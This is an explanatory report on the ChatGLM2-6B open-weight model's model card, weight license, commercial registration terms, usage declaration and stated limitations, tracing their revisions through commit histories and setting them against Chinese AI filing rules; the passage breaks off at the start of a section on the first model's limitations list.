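# The ChatGLM2-6B model card and license: commercial terms, usage declaration and stated limitations

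## The model and the documents published with it

ChatGLM2-6B is an artificial intelligence model that converses in Chinese and English. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, and a research group at Tsinghua University released it on 25 June 2023 as the successor to their ChatGLM-6B of March 2023. It is an open-weight model, which means the developers published its weights (its trained numerical parameters) online, and anyone who has the files can run the model on their own machine. They also published a long introduction, a shorter description on the download page, and two licenses. The developers use these documents to set terms for commercial use, ask users to avoid certain applications, and warn that the model makes mistakes. They revised the texts several times in the first month, so any statement about "the license" or "the model card" needs a date.

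### The developers and their two models

The Tsinghua partner is the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) in the university's computer science department. It published under the account name THUDM on the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Zhipu AI is now called Z.ai, and the model's Hugging Face repository, *chatglm2-6b*, is now under the account zai-org, although the sample code on the card still uses the old THUDM address. In a July 2023 slide deck, *ChatGLM*, Yuxiao Dong (东昱晓) credits the technology to KEG, Zhipu and two other Tsinghua laboratories, and names Zhipu alone as the source of the computing power for training ChatGLM.

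The first model, ChatGLM-6B, came out on 14 March 2023. According to its model card, THUDM's *ChatGLM-6B*, it has 6.2 billion parameters and was trained on about one trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of Chinese and English text. It was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Dong reports three million downloads from Hugging Face by 23 June. ChatGLM2-6B followed on 25 June and had 880,000 downloads by 8 July.

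The Hugging Face card *ChatGLM2-6B* gives the basic facts about the second model. The developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens and then trained it further to give answers that people prefer. They also lengthened its context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The base model (the model after general pre-training) can handle 32,000 tokens, up from about 2,000, but the developers used a context of only 8,000 tokens for the dialogue training.

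According to the card, 6 GB of graphics memory at 4-bit precision also allows conversations of 8,000 tokens, up from about 1,000 with the first model. At 4-bit precision, the computer stores most parameters in four binary digits each instead of the sixteen used in the published files, which saves a great deal of space but loses some accuracy. The GitHub introduction, also titled *ChatGLM2-6B*, gives the supporting measurements. Generating 8,192 tokens took 5.1 GB at 4-bit precision and 12.8 GB at 16-bit, while the first model ran out of memory after 1,119 tokens on a 6 GB graphics card. Much of the gain comes from multi-query attention, which shrinks the record of earlier text that the model keeps in memory while it writes.

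### Why the documents matter for a model of this kind

Zhipu also offers a larger ChatGLM model through a website, chatglm.cn. The operator of a website can filter requests, fix a fault for every user at once, or shut the service down. Someone who has downloaded ChatGLM2-6B can run it offline without further contact with Zhipu. It runs even without a graphics card, though slowly, on a computer with about 32 GB of memory. The developers cannot monitor its use or take the copy back. The permission in the Model License is revocable (duzx16, *Update MODEL_LICENSE*, 2023), but revoking it would end only a legal right, and the downloaded files would remain on the user's computer.

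The developers can therefore influence how people use the model mainly through written terms and warnings, which only affect people who read them. Some users may never see them, because the sample code loads the model with one command that fetches the weights from Hugging Face without displaying any of the documents.

### Four documents and what each contains

The README introduces the code repository on GitHub and is written in Chinese, with a separate English version. It is by far the most detailed of the four documents, with benchmark tables, installation instructions, the usage declaration (a request to avoid harmful uses and services that lack a safety assessment and legal approval) and the limitations statement (a warning that output may be inaccurate and that the model is easily misled). The Hugging Face card is a shorter description on the page where users download the weights. Its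 file is also named README.md, but in this report "README" always means the GitHub document.

The Model License governs the weights. The code is under Apache-2.0, an open-source license that permits commercial use and modification. The source text of the model card, THUDM's *ChatGLM2-6B*, links "Apache-2.0" to a file called LICENSE, but the Hugging Face repository has no such file.

The table shows where each statement appears. The README column describes the English version from February 2025. By then, the team had added announcements of its later GLM-4 models at the top.

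| Statement | README (February 2025) | Hugging Face card (August 2026) | Model License (14 July 2023) | Apache-2.0 license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, context length, memory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Benchmark results | Full tables | Percentage gains only | No | No |
| Weak understanding of very long documents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limitations statement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usage declaration | Yes | No | No | No |
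| Free commercial use after a questionnaire | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on military and illegal use | No | No | Yes | No |
| Disclaimer of liability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for the code |

The usage declaration and the limitations statement appear only in the GitHub README, so a person who reads the whole Hugging Face card and downloads the files will not have seen either. The card links to GitHub but describes the link as the place for more instructions on running demos and saving memory, which gives a reader looking for warnings little reason to follow it. The card's section on licenses is only in Chinese, which puts English readers at a further disadvantage.

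On 25 June 2023, the account duzx16 replaced the text of the model card with a description of the new model. *Update README.md* (2023) records the change line by line. The launch text listed three features (performance, context and efficiency) and one weakness, with very long documents. It had no usage declaration and no general warning about accuracy.

A mirror of the same change, duzx16's *Update README.md*, also preserves the deleted lines, which suggest how the gap arose. The first draft of the card was the ChatGLM-6B card, including its title. That older card had no declaration or general warning either, so the developers most likely carried over a template that lacked them. Nothing in the record indicates that they left them out deliberately. The current card still introduces its sample code as a way to call "ChatGLM-6B", and in the sample conversation the model greets the user under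 that name.

It is harder to establish whether the README had the declaration from the first day. An undated copy of an earlier version, in ecosyste.ms' *ChatGLM2-6B*, has lost its Chinese characters but keeps "iOS" and "Windows App" where the later declaration mentions apps. Its license section has a Zhipu e-mail address and no visible link to a questionnaire. This evidence is thin, but it is consistent with the declaration predating the July revisions.

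### How the commit histories date each change

GitHub and Hugging Face both store files with Git, a system that keeps every saved version. Each saved change, or commit, has a date, an account name, a short description, an identifying code and a link to the previous commit. Comparing a commit with the previous one shows which lines someone added or removed. Another view shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Readers can use these records to find out what a user would have read on a given day, even if the files have changed since.

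For the repository as a whole, THUDM's *Commit History* (2023) shows that the account zxdu20 uploaded most of the weight files on 24 June and that the card and the license followed on the 25th. The license file has only two commits in THUDM's *Commit History* (2023), dated 25 June and 14 July. The card changed more often. THUDM's *Commit History* (2023) for that file lists twelve commits between 25 June and 20 July, ten of them by duzx16:

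| Date (2023) | Commit | Change to the card |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | a5172e3 | First draft, a copy of the ChatGLM-6B card |
| 25 June | d0886d5 | Description of ChatGLM2-6B replaces the draft |
| 25 June | 0ade0d3 | Version number goes from v0.1.0 to v1.0 |
| 25 June | a6d54fa | Link at the top now leads to the ChatGLM2-6B code, no longer to the first model's |
| 26 June | b9c9fe6 | Newer version of a required software library |
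| 26 June | a87be29 | Task label, to help people find the model |
| 27 June | 754e0ad | Task label removed |
| 29 June | 4d01789 | New link to the Slack chat group |
| 14 July | 009d463 | Fourth feature, "More Open License", with a link to the questionnaire |
| 19 July | 96ff87f | New questionnaire address in the Chinese text |
| 19 July | 8773934 | New questionnaire address in the English text |
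| 20 July | b1502f4 | Typing error corrected |

Most of the commits are housekeeping. The exception is duzx16's *Update README* (2023) of 14 July, which first stated on the card that free commercial use was possible after registration. The commit just before it, made the same day, revised the license, so the developers changed the license first and then the card. Five days later, another *Update README* (2023) by duzx16 moved the questionnaire from a form on Feishu, an office platform, to an address at bigmodel.cn. None of the twelve commits added the usage declaration or the limitations statement.

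All of the 880,000 downloads that Dong counted by 8 July took place before the revision, when the original license was online and the model card had no summary of the commercial terms. The old texts remain in the Git history, but Git does not notify people who had already downloaded the model of the revision.

### The card against the model card standard

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a model card, a short document under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or the conditions for which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The standard is voluntary but still useful for judging a model card, because it starts from what an outsider needs to know before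 using someone else's model.

The ChatGLM2-6B card covers model details reasonably well, including the version, training method, context length and references to papers. It has almost nothing on intended use. It describes a chat model for two languages that academic and registered commercial users may use, but not which tasks the developers had in mind or which they consider unsuitable. Medical advice would be an obvious case to address, since the model advises someone who cannot sleep in the card's sample conversation.

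The card gives the amount of training data and its two languages. It does not name the sources, describe how the developers filtered the text or give a cut-off date. It has no section on ethical considerations and does not break down performance by topic or user group. The only evaluation results it gives are percentage gains over the first model on four benchmarks. In the card's source text, the words "evaluation results" link to a heading that the card does not have. The evaluation tables are in the README.

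Together, the two documents fill part of the gap. The usage declaration partly serves as a list of unsuitable uses, and the limitations statement partly covers the caveats. But the README adds little about training data beyond a general assurance that the developers tried to keep it compliant and accurate, and it has no discussion of bias or of effects on particular groups.

The card also has no machine-readable license label. Hugging Face lets developers enter a license in a block of data at the top of the file, which its search filters use, but this card's block contains only the languages and three tags. GitHub's automatic label doesn't identify the license either. Star History's *zai-org/ChatGLM2-6B* (2026) reproduces that label as "NOASSERTION", the code for a license that the software could not match to a standard one. A company that screens models by license label would have to open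 the Model License and read it.

### The card today

The model is old by the standards of the field, and work on it has almost stopped. On 8 May 2026 the GitHub repository had 15,600 stars (bookmarks by users), with no new ones and no changes to the code that week. But the Hugging Face card was still online on 25 August 2026 and showed 429,014 downloads of the weights for the preceding month. The first model's card showed 5,422 in May. These figures count requests for files, so a server that downloads the model at every restart adds to the total each time, and the number of people using the model may be far smaller.

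## The license on the weights and the terms for commercial use

The weights are covered by the Model License, which has not changed since 14 July 2023. *The ChatGLM2-6B License*, by the ChatGLM2-6B Model Team, has six short clauses, first in Chinese and then in English. It does not limit commercial use, but the README and the Hugging Face card both tell businesses to complete a registration questionnaire that the license doesn't mention. Most of the uncertainty about commercial use comes from this mismatch.

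### The six clauses

The license defines the licensor as the "ChatGLM2-6B Model Team" and the "Software" as the weights only. It names neither Zhipu nor Tsinghua as a party. A business has to guess who is granting the permission, and who could withdraw it, from the contact address at the end, which belongs to Zhipu.

The Model License gives the user a worldwide copyright license that is royalty-free (the user pays nothing) and non-exclusive (others can have the same permission). It is also non-transferable and non-sublicensable, so a company can't transfer its permission to another company or extend it to its customers. The licensor can revoke the license, and the text sets no grounds or notice period for doing so, which is awkward for a company that plans to spend months building a product on the model. The Apache-2.0 license on the code is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms,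 and it also covers patents, which the Model License leaves out.

The clause also requires users to include "the above copyright notice" in every copy, but there is no copyright notice above it. The sentence evidently comes from the MIT License, a short and very permissive software license that does begin with such a notice. The MIT License expressly allows users to copy, modify, merge, publish and distribute the software. The English version of the Model License grants only the right "to use the Software", and the other verbs appear only in the next clause, which forbids all these activities for certain purposes. The natural reading is that users may copy and modify the weights for any other purpose, since the ban would otherwise be pointless, but the license does not expressly say so.

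The license prohibits using, copying, modifying or distributing the weights for military or illegal purposes, or for acts that may undermine China's national security and unity, harm the public interest or infringe people's rights. It defines none of these terms, so it is unclear, for example, whether a help-desk bot for a defense ministry's civilian staff has a military purpose, or which country's law decides what is illegal.

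**Disclaimer and limitation of liability.** The developers provide the weights "as is". They do not promise that the weights are fit for any particular purpose, or that using them infringes nobody's rights. If an author sued a company over text in the training data, the company could not expect the developers to pay. The developers also exclude liability for all direct and indirect losses, except where the law forbids this. Under Article 506 of China's Civil Code, a party cannot exclude liability for personal injury, or for property damage that it causes deliberately or through gross negligence. *The ChatGLM-6B License*, the ChatGLM-6B Model Team's license for the first model, has the same disclaimer and limitation of liability.

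Chinese law governs the license, and disputes go to the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. For a small company abroad, a case there could easily cost more than the amount in dispute.

The license ends with an unnumbered note that it is "subject to update to a more comprehensive version". The note does not specify how users would learn of an update or whether new terms would apply to copies they already have. No such version has appeared in this file, and the latest edit in its published history is dated 14 July 2023 (THUDM, 2023).

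### Differences between the Chinese and English texts

No clause says which language prevails if the two texts differ. They do differ in a few places, mostly in the grant and the restrictions:

| Subject | English text | Chinese text (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A copyright license "to use the Software" | A copyright license, with no stated activity |
| Security | Acts that "may undermine China's national security" | Acts that endanger national security |
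| Individual rights | "the rights and interests of human beings" | Personal rights and interests (人身权益) |

The English text grants less and forbids more than the Chinese text. It forbids acts that may undermine security, while the Chinese text forbids acts that do endanger it. The English phrase for individual rights could also cover property rights, whereas the Chinese term usually refers only to rights attached to the person, such as life, health and reputation.

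The missing word "China" probably matters least, because the license is governed by Chinese law and a Beijing court would almost certainly take "national security" to mean China's. A reader in another country, though, might take the Chinese sentence as a general rule against harming any state.

The Chinese text looks like a hasty translation of the English. The list of forbidden activities uses the same Chinese verb twice, for "copy" and "reproduce", and the disclaimer ends with a stray word for "software" that doesn't fit the sentence. The commit history also suggests a translation. An edit by duzx16 on 14 July added 35 lines to the license and removed three, and 32 of the new lines were the Chinese text. For the first 19 days, therefore, a model that its developers had built largely for Chinese speakers had a license only in English.

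That history is a reason to treat the English text as the original. But a court in Haidian works in Chinese and would have an official-looking Chinese text to read. It is safer for a company to follow whichever version is stricter on each point.

### How the commercial terms changed in 2023

The license on the first model is the older of the two. THUDM (2023) lists three commits to that file: the original on 13 March, the day before the model's release, and edits on 24 May and 8 July. Together with the two commits for ChatGLM2-6B, they give this sequence:

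| Date (2023) | License on ChatGLM-6B | License on ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | First version | – |
| 24 May | Revised version | – |
| 25 June | No change | First version, in English only |
| 8 July | No limits on commercial use; excludes ChatGLM2-6B | No change |
| 14 July | No change | No limits on commercial use; Chinese text added |

In July, duzx16 changed the same two English sentences, the grant and the main restriction, in both files. The earlier versions of these sentences very probably ended as they do in the license for GLM-130B, a much larger model that the same developers released in August 2022. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of license texts, reproduces that license in its entry *GLM-130B License* and classes it as non-commercial. Under that license, people may use the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" and not for "any commercial, military,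 or illegal purposes". Apart from names and contact details, the rest of its English text matches the later licenses.

A stray comma supports this reconstruction. The current ban is on "military, or illegal purposes", but a list of two needs no comma. The comma would make sense if someone had deleted "commercial" from a list of three.

If the reconstruction is right, the early license ruled out some non-commercial uses as well as commercial ones. A teacher who used the model in class, or someone who chatted with it for fun, would have had no permission because neither was doing research. The July edit permitted these uses too, although the card still mentions only academic research and commercial use.

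#### What the launch README offered

The README of June 2023 offered businesses an exception to the license. The Chinese technology blog 鹤啸九天, in *ChatGLM 系列* (2023), copied the README's list of new features, whose fourth item was headed "More open license" (更开放的协议). According to this item, the weights were completely open for academic research, and commercial use was also allowed with official written permission. The developers also welcomed donations from businesses that found the model useful, to support the development of ChatGLM3, the next model.

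The early copy of the README in ecosyste.ms' *ChatGLM2-6B* supports the blog's version, since its fourth item also ends with the name ChatGLM3. The name also appears in the license section, just before the Zhipu e-mail address, presumably that of the person to ask for permission.

Neither copy lists a fee. The request for donations suggests that the developers had no fixed price in mind, but Zhipu might still have charged companies that wrote to it. The texts establish only that a business had to ask first and that Zhipu could refuse.

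#### Six days in July

The 8 July edit permitted commercial use of ChatGLM-6B but did not cover ChatGLM2-6B. It added a parenthesis to the definition of the "Software" in the ChatGLM-6B Model Team's *The ChatGLM-6B License*, excluding "the second-generation model ChatGLM2-6B and subsequent models". The definition already named only ChatGLM-6B, so the addition was not strictly necessary. The developers presumably wanted to stop readers from thinking "ChatGLM-6B" meant the whole family.

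For six days, until the edit of 14 July, the license for the older and weaker ChatGLM-6B had no ban on commercial use, while ChatGLM2-6B still required written permission. The ChatGLM-6B license still contains the exclusion, which in practice keeps out ChatGLM3 and later models.

The ChatGLM-6B card changed in the same order as the ChatGLM2-6B card. In the commit right after the license edit, duzx16 added a sentence that allowed free commercial use after registration, with a link to an online questionnaire. Later, duzx16 linked to the same questionnaire on the ChatGLM2-6B card.

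Zhipu and the Tsinghua group announced the new policy for both models on 14 July. By then, downloads of ChatGLM2-6B had passed 1.2 million. The current license has no provision for copies downloaded before the change, although a user could download the weights again.

The only reason the announcement gave for the timing was a wish to support China's open-source models. Competition may also have influenced it. Longport's *Big Model "Android Moment"* linked the decision to Meta's planned release of a commercial version of its LLaMA model, and compared both to the arrival of Android, Google's free operating system for phones.

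### A customer-service bot under the final terms

Suppose that in August 2023 an online shop in Hangzhou downloads the weights, trains them further on its old customer chats and runs the result on its own servers as a bot that answers questions about deliveries and returns.

The Model License alone places few restrictions on the shop. It is free of charge, and its ban on military and illegal uses does not cover answering customers. The ban on sublicensing does not affect the shop either, because customers receive the bot's answers, not a copy of the weights. If the bot promises a refund that the shop does not offer, the shop has to deal with the consequences itself.

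The model card, *ChatGLM2-6B*, allows free commercial use "after completing the questionnaire", and the README has the same condition. The July announcement required companies to register and also to obtain authorization (获得授权). These texts don't make clear whether submitting the form is enough or whether a company has to wait for a reply.

There is a good argument that a shop using the weights commercially would not break the license by skipping the registration questionnaire. The card refers users of the weights to the Model License, which neither requires registration nor mentions any other terms, so someone who read only the license would have no reason to look for a form. The developers rewrote the license on the same day that they added the questionnaire to the card, and could have included the requirement then.

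The developers could answer that they attached a condition every time they publicly offered commercial use. On this view, the license sets the general terms, while the model card and the README state who may use the model for business. They could add that the license is revocable, so they could end the shop's permission even if it had broken no rule.

The first argument seems better supported by the text, but the shop has little to gain from testing it. Filling in the form takes a few minutes, and a dated copy of the submission, kept with a copy of the license, would be useful evidence in a dispute. Registration would not resolve every issue, since the README includes a separate request not to use the model for services without a safety assessment and filing.

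Neither the license nor the card covers the case where a software firm builds the bot and installs it on the computers of fifty shops, which is a common way to sell business software. Each shop then has its own copy of the weights, and the firm cannot pass its permission on to the shops. The safest reading is that every shop needs permission directly from the developers, and probably its own registration.

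### The objection that the license is not open source

The developers call the model open source. The repository's Chinese title describes it as an open-source (开源) chat model, while the English title uses only the word "open". A user later complained to the developers of ChatGLM3, which has a similar license, that they presented that model as open source while restricting what people could do with it. The user cited the definition of open source published by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that reviews software licenses, and the group's criticism of Meta's license for Llama 2. The user gave Alibaba's license for its Qwen models and Microsoft's use of the MIT License as better examples.

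The objection also applies to ChatGLM2-6B. Under the Open Source Definition, a license may not exclude any field of activity, but this one bans military use. The definition also requires that the rights pass to everyone who receives a copy, without a further license. The ban on sublicensing makes it doubtful that they do, and requiring businesses to register would plainly conflict with this rule. The earlier license was even further from the definition because it restricted business use, which the definition lists as an example of what a license may not restrict.

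ChatGLM2-6B is more accurately called "open-weight" than "open source." Its code is open source, and researchers can study and modify the weights for free, but the license on the weights restricts how they can be used. The Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow such restrictions, even well-meant ones like a ban on military use, which many people would welcome.

The user also predicted that the community would not use ChatGLM3 widely without a truly free license. There is some reason to doubt this, since the earlier models reached millions of downloads under stricter terms. But download counts do not show how many companies avoided the models, and companies have the most reason to care about the license.

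### Later GLM licenses

The developers kept the 2023 arrangement for the next model, ChatGLM3-6B. Its license is dated 26 October (THUDM, 2023), and its model card, *ChatGLM3-6B*, again combines open access for research with a questionnaire.

Zhipu AI released GLM-4-9B in 2024 under a longer license. It kept the ban on military and illegal purposes, the disclaimer and the Haidian court's jurisdiction over disputes, and added rules about credit. Anyone who distributes the model must include a copy of the license and display "Built with glm-4" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. If they use it to create or improve another model that they distribute, that model's name must begin with "glm-4". Meta had introduced very similar rules for Llama 3 a few months earlier.

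The new text also clarified some points that were vague in the ChatGLM2-6B license. It lists the rights that users must respect, including trade secrets, intellectual property, reputation and property, while the older Chinese text has only the general term for personal rights. It also requires users to follow the laws and ethical standards of the place where they use the model. This would change nothing for the shop in Hangzhou, but a company in Brazil would know that Brazilian law applies.

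In 2025 Zhipu moved to a standard license for its leading open-weight models. GLM-4.5, released that July, is under the MIT License, which lets a company use, modify, sell and sublicense the model without registering or asking permission, as long as it keeps the copyright and license notice. The license does not ban military use. The change did not extend to ChatGLM2-6B, whose card still referred users to the questionnaire and the 2023 Model License in August 2026.

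## The usage declaration and the disclaimer of responsibility

In addition to the license and questionnaire, the README has a usage declaration directly below the list of new features. In it, the developers ask people not to use the model for harmful purposes or in services that lack a safety assessment and a filing (备案, a registration with the Chinese authorities). In the next paragraph, they disclaim responsibility for what may go wrong. The wording below comes from README versions from 2024 or later, which also advertise GLM-4.

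### What the developers ask for

The declaration begins with the purpose of the release, which is to advance large language models together with the open-source community. This stated purpose doesn't restrict how the model may be used. The feature list just above the declaration allows commercial use, so a company may use the model purely for profit and contribute nothing to that community.

The developers then ask "developers and everyone" to obey the open-source license. The Chinese README, *ChatGLM2-6B*, links that term to the Model License, which isn't open source by the usual definition.

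The request to avoid certain uses covers the model, the code and anything derived from the project, such as a customer-service bot retrained from the model. This goes further than the licenses, since Apache-2.0 doesn't limit what people use the code for. The developers ask people to avoid any purpose that "may" cause harm, which could describe almost any use of a chat model. They give no examples of harm and leave readers to judge for themselves.

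The declaration ends by stating that the project team has so far built no applications on ChatGLM2-6B, whether for the web, Android, iOS or Windows. The team doesn't explain why it mentions this. The statement would help users recognize that an app advertised as ChatGLM2-6B came from someone else. It would also help the developers argue that they had published a model and were not running a service, a distinction that matters under Chinese rules.

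The statement soon became doubtful. On 25 July 2023 the developers announced CodeGeeX2, a programming model built on ChatGLM2-6B. According to THUDM's English README for the first model, they also upgraded the backend of the CodeGeeX plugin, a programming assistant for code editors. The statement covers "any applications", although the plugin isn't one of the four kinds it lists and a different team may have built it. The statement was still in the Chinese README in 2024, a few lines above the CodeGeeX2 announcement.

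### "Filing" in Chinese, "legal approval" in English

The English README, *ChatGLM2-6B*, differs from the Chinese one in three places that affect the meaning:

| Subject | Chinese text (translated) | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the request | One sentence, in which "earnestly ask" (恳请) covers both the license and the uses to avoid | A request to obey the license, then a separate sentence that begins "Do not use" |
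| Who might suffer harm | The country and society (国家和社会) | "nations or societies" |
| Official steps | Safety assessment and filing (安全评估和备案) | "safety assessments and legal approval" |

The English version sounds stricter because the translator split the sentence and turned half of a request into a command. It also covers more countries. Chinese nouns have no plural, so 国家 could mean any country, but most readers of a Chinese text about harm to "the country and society" would think of China.

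The difference between filing and approval matters most in practice. Someone who needs approval must wait for an official to grant it, while filing is, at least on paper, a lighter procedure. Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company has ten working days after launching a service to give the authorities its name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. If the documents are complete, the authorities must record the filing within thirty working days and issue a number.

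"Legal approval" is therefore a poor translation of the word, although it fairly describes what happened later. After China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, regulators began testing chatbots before they could open to the public, and a filing came to work much like a permit. But in June 2023 the translation would have misled an English reader about the written rules, and the reader would have had no Chinese term to look up.

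### The Chinese rules on assessment and filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had required assessments and filings for some online services well before ChatGLM2-6B came out. In 2023 it extended these duties to generative AI:

| Rules | Status | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment provisions | In force since 30 November 2018 | Online services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people assess their own security and submit a report |
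| Algorithm provisions | In force since 1 March 2022 | Services of the same kind file their recommendation algorithms, including those that generate content |
| Deep synthesis provisions | In force since 10 January 2023 | Services of the same kind that generate text, images, sound or video file their algorithms, and so do their technical supporters |
| Draft measures on generative AI | Published 11 April 2023 for comment | Anyone offering generative AI to the public applies for an assessment and files the algorithm before launch |
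| Interim Measures on generative AI | Published 13 July 2023, in force from 15 August | Public generative AI services that can shape opinion or mobilize people carry out an assessment and file the algorithm |

When the developers released the model on 25 June 2023, the April draft had no legal force, but the three older sets of rules did, so the words "safety assessment and filing" referred to existing legal duties.

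The assessment and filing duties depended on whether a service had "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The 2018 provisions list forums, blogs, chat rooms, live streams and similar services, along with any other channel for expressing public opinion or organizing people to act. A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't obviously belong on this list. The April draft would have required the assessment and filing for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final measures restored the condition, which on paper narrowed the duties again.

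The draft measures applied to people who developed or used generative AI to serve the public in China, and had no express exemption for anyone else. Article 2 of the final version, the Interim Measures, exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Tsinghua student could experiment with ChatGLM2-6B, and a factory could use it to search its own maintenance manuals, without an assessment or a filing under these measures.

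The Hangzhou shop is in a different position because it serves the public. The Interim Measures would apply to its bot from 15 August 2023, and Article 9 would make the shop responsible for the bot's answers as the producer of the content. It is less clear whether the shop would also need an assessment and a filing. A bot that explains how to return shoes doesn't give anyone a platform for opinions. But it might also answer a question about politics if the shop hadn't restricted it to shopping, so a cautious shop would ask the regulator's local office before launch.

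The declaration makes none of these distinctions. The developers ask people not to use the model for "any" service without an assessment and a filing. Taken literally, this would include the factory's internal search tool, which needs neither, and a bot in Brazil for Brazilian customers, whose owner would have no reason to file anything in Beijing. The developers probably meant services for which Chinese law requires these steps, but they don't say so.

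#### The timing of the July changes

The developers revised the ChatGLM2-6B license one day after the CAC published the final measures, but nothing in the documents connects the two. The timing is weak evidence that the measures' exemption for research and narrower filing duty made the developers more comfortable with commercial use, because they had already revised the first model's license in the same way on 8 July, before the measures were published. They may still have known what was coming, since the draft had been public for three months.

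### The declaration for the first model

The Chinese README for ChatGLM-6B very probably had a similar declaration by early July 2023. A copy of THUDM's text has lost its Chinese characters, but it still has a link to the Model License, followed by "iOS" and "Windows App" between bold markers, which fits the later declaration. The copy seems to date from around that time, because its latest news is the release of ChatGLM2-6B on 25 June and it doesn't link to the registration questionnaire that the developers introduced in July.

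This evidence makes it unlikely that the final measures of 13 July prompted the developers to write the declaration, though the April draft or the older rules could have. It doesn't show whether the declaration was there at the model's release on 14 March or, if not, when the developers added it.

In this version, the paragraph after the declaration linked to another part of the same README, most likely the section on the model's known weaknesses. The ChatGLM2-6B disclaimer has no link, and its README has no such section.

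THUDM's English README for the first model still had neither the declaration nor the disclaimer in late July 2023, although it already offered free commercial use after registration. A company in Singapore that wanted to serve customers in China could have read the whole document and registered without learning that China had filing rules. The ChatGLM2-6B README does include the declaration, in both Chinese and English.

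### The disclaimer of responsibility

In the paragraph after the declaration, the developers warn about inaccurate output, then say they accept none of the risks or responsibilities arising from data security, public opinion, or cases where the model is "misled, abused, disseminated, or improperly used".

"Public opinion risks" is a literal translation of 舆情风险, which in Chinese business language usually means the risk of a public outcry. If a shop's chatbot insulted a customer and a screenshot spread on social media, the shop would have to deal with the anger and any questions from officials. The word "disseminated" is odder, since the Model License appears to allow distributing the model for most purposes.

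The license already excludes liability for losses in general terms, so the README mainly adds a list of the problems the developers had in mind. It is unclear how much legal protection this gives them. The developers disclaim responsibility in the name of "our project", which is not a company or a person. The disclaimer could at most affect people who use the model. A customer who loses money by following the bot's advice has not agreed to anything in the README, and neither has a person whose private data the model repeats from its training text. A private statement also cannot change a party's duties to a regulator.

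For a public service in China, the disclaimer and the law have much the same effect, because the Interim Measures make the service provider responsible for the output. The developers' own duties are less clear, because the deep synthesis provisions also require "technical supporters" of a service to file, and a team that publishes weights for others to build on might count as one. Neither the April draft nor the final measures mention downloadable weights.

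### How much force the declaration has

In the Chinese text, the developers make a request rather than impose a prohibition. They attach no penalty, and the documents don't describe how they would detect or respond to noncompliance. The registration questionnaire could have helped them begin checking, since it identifies companies that use the model commercially, but neither the README nor the card connects registration with assessment or filing.

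The license indirectly gives the request some force. It bans illegal purposes, so if Chinese law requires the shop to file and the shop doesn't, the developers could argue that the shop is breaking the license as well as the law. That argument might fail, because answering customers is a lawful purpose even without the filing. Where the law requires no filing, a user who ignores the request breaks no rule.

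Still, there is a reasonable case for the declaration. Many people who downloaded the model were students, hobbyists or small firms that had never dealt with the internet regulator, and one sentence was enough to alert them to a duty they might not have heard of. The declaration also puts that duty on the party best placed to carry it out. An assessment has to cover a particular service, including its users, filters and complaints procedure, and the developers of a downloadable model don't know these in advance.

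The layout of the Chinese README weakens this case. The developers put two sentences of this passage in bold, one saying that they have built no applications and one refusing responsibility. Both protect the developers, while the request to users is in ordinary type. Further down, they give commands for starting a web demo and recommend a script that can serve as the back end of "any" ChatGPT-based application, but they don't repeat the request. A demo on one's own computer is not a public service, but the same script could run one, so this would have been a good place for a reminder.

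A critic could also say that the declaration lets the developers gain users and reputation from a model that anyone can run, while leaving the legal work and the blame to others. This is partly fair. Only the deployer can assess a finished service, but the developers could have named the rules, linked to them and explained in two sentences which services the rules cover. The declaration is a useful notice to people who want to follow the law, but it does almost nothing to stop anyone else.

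The developers' request also carried over to ChatGLM3, in wording close to the original. *ChatGLM3-6B*, a page on the website through which the chip company NVIDIA offers the model, again has "developers and everyone" "earnestly requested" to avoid harmful activities, as well as services that have not been "evaluated and registered". Another paragraph on the page uses the phrase "security reviews and filings", which is closer to the Chinese. The page also prohibits using the model's output to mislead people, and tells developers and users to build their own safeguards. It limits use to internal study and testing, and directs anyone with commercial plans to Zhipu's questionnaire.

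## The stated limitations and the evidence behind them

In the English README, *ChatGLM2-6B*, the developers refuse responsibility and, in the same paragraph, write that they cannot guarantee accurate output because the model is small and its output is partly random. They add that the model "can easily be misled". The feature list mentions another weakness, with very long documents. These warnings are reasonable, but the developers had published a longer and franker list for the first model.

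### What the developers admit

ChatGLM2-6B has only about six billion parameters, and smaller models generally retain fewer facts and do worse on problems with several steps. The developers' own results support this explanation. In the Chinese README, *ChatGLM2-6B*, the chat version of ChatGLM2-12B, a model about twice the size, scores higher than the smaller one on all four benchmarks.

A chat model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Randomness explains this variation better than it explains the errors. Users can make the answers repeatable by having the software always take the most probable token, but if the model has learned something false, it will then repeat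 the same mistake every time.

The model may be misled into agreeing with a user's false statement. For example, a customer of the Hangzhou shop could write that the shop had promised free returns for a year, and the bot might confirm it. The developers describe no test of this weakness and no way to reduce it.

**Long documents.** The developers say that the model has "limited understanding" of very long documents supplied in one message. They advertise a longer context in the same item, but a document can fit into the context without the model understanding it well. On 31 July 2023 they released a separate model for longer texts, ChatGLM2-6B-32K. They later replaced the statement about limited understanding in the Chinese README with a link to the new model. The English README and the Hugging Face card, *ChatGLM2-6B*, kept the statement.

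The English text is the better guide. The card's change log lists only version 1.0 of the original model, so there is no sign that the developers fixed the weakness in those weights. Both READMEs also give long-document understanding as an example of what the second model does better than the first, but it could be better than the first and still be poor at this.

### The first model's longer list

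The link in ChatGLM-6B's disclaimer led to a section titled 局限性 ("limitations"). A copy of the repository on Hugging Face, whose latest news item is from 25 July 2023, includes a folder of example images for that section. The wording in the table comes from a 2024 or later version of the README.

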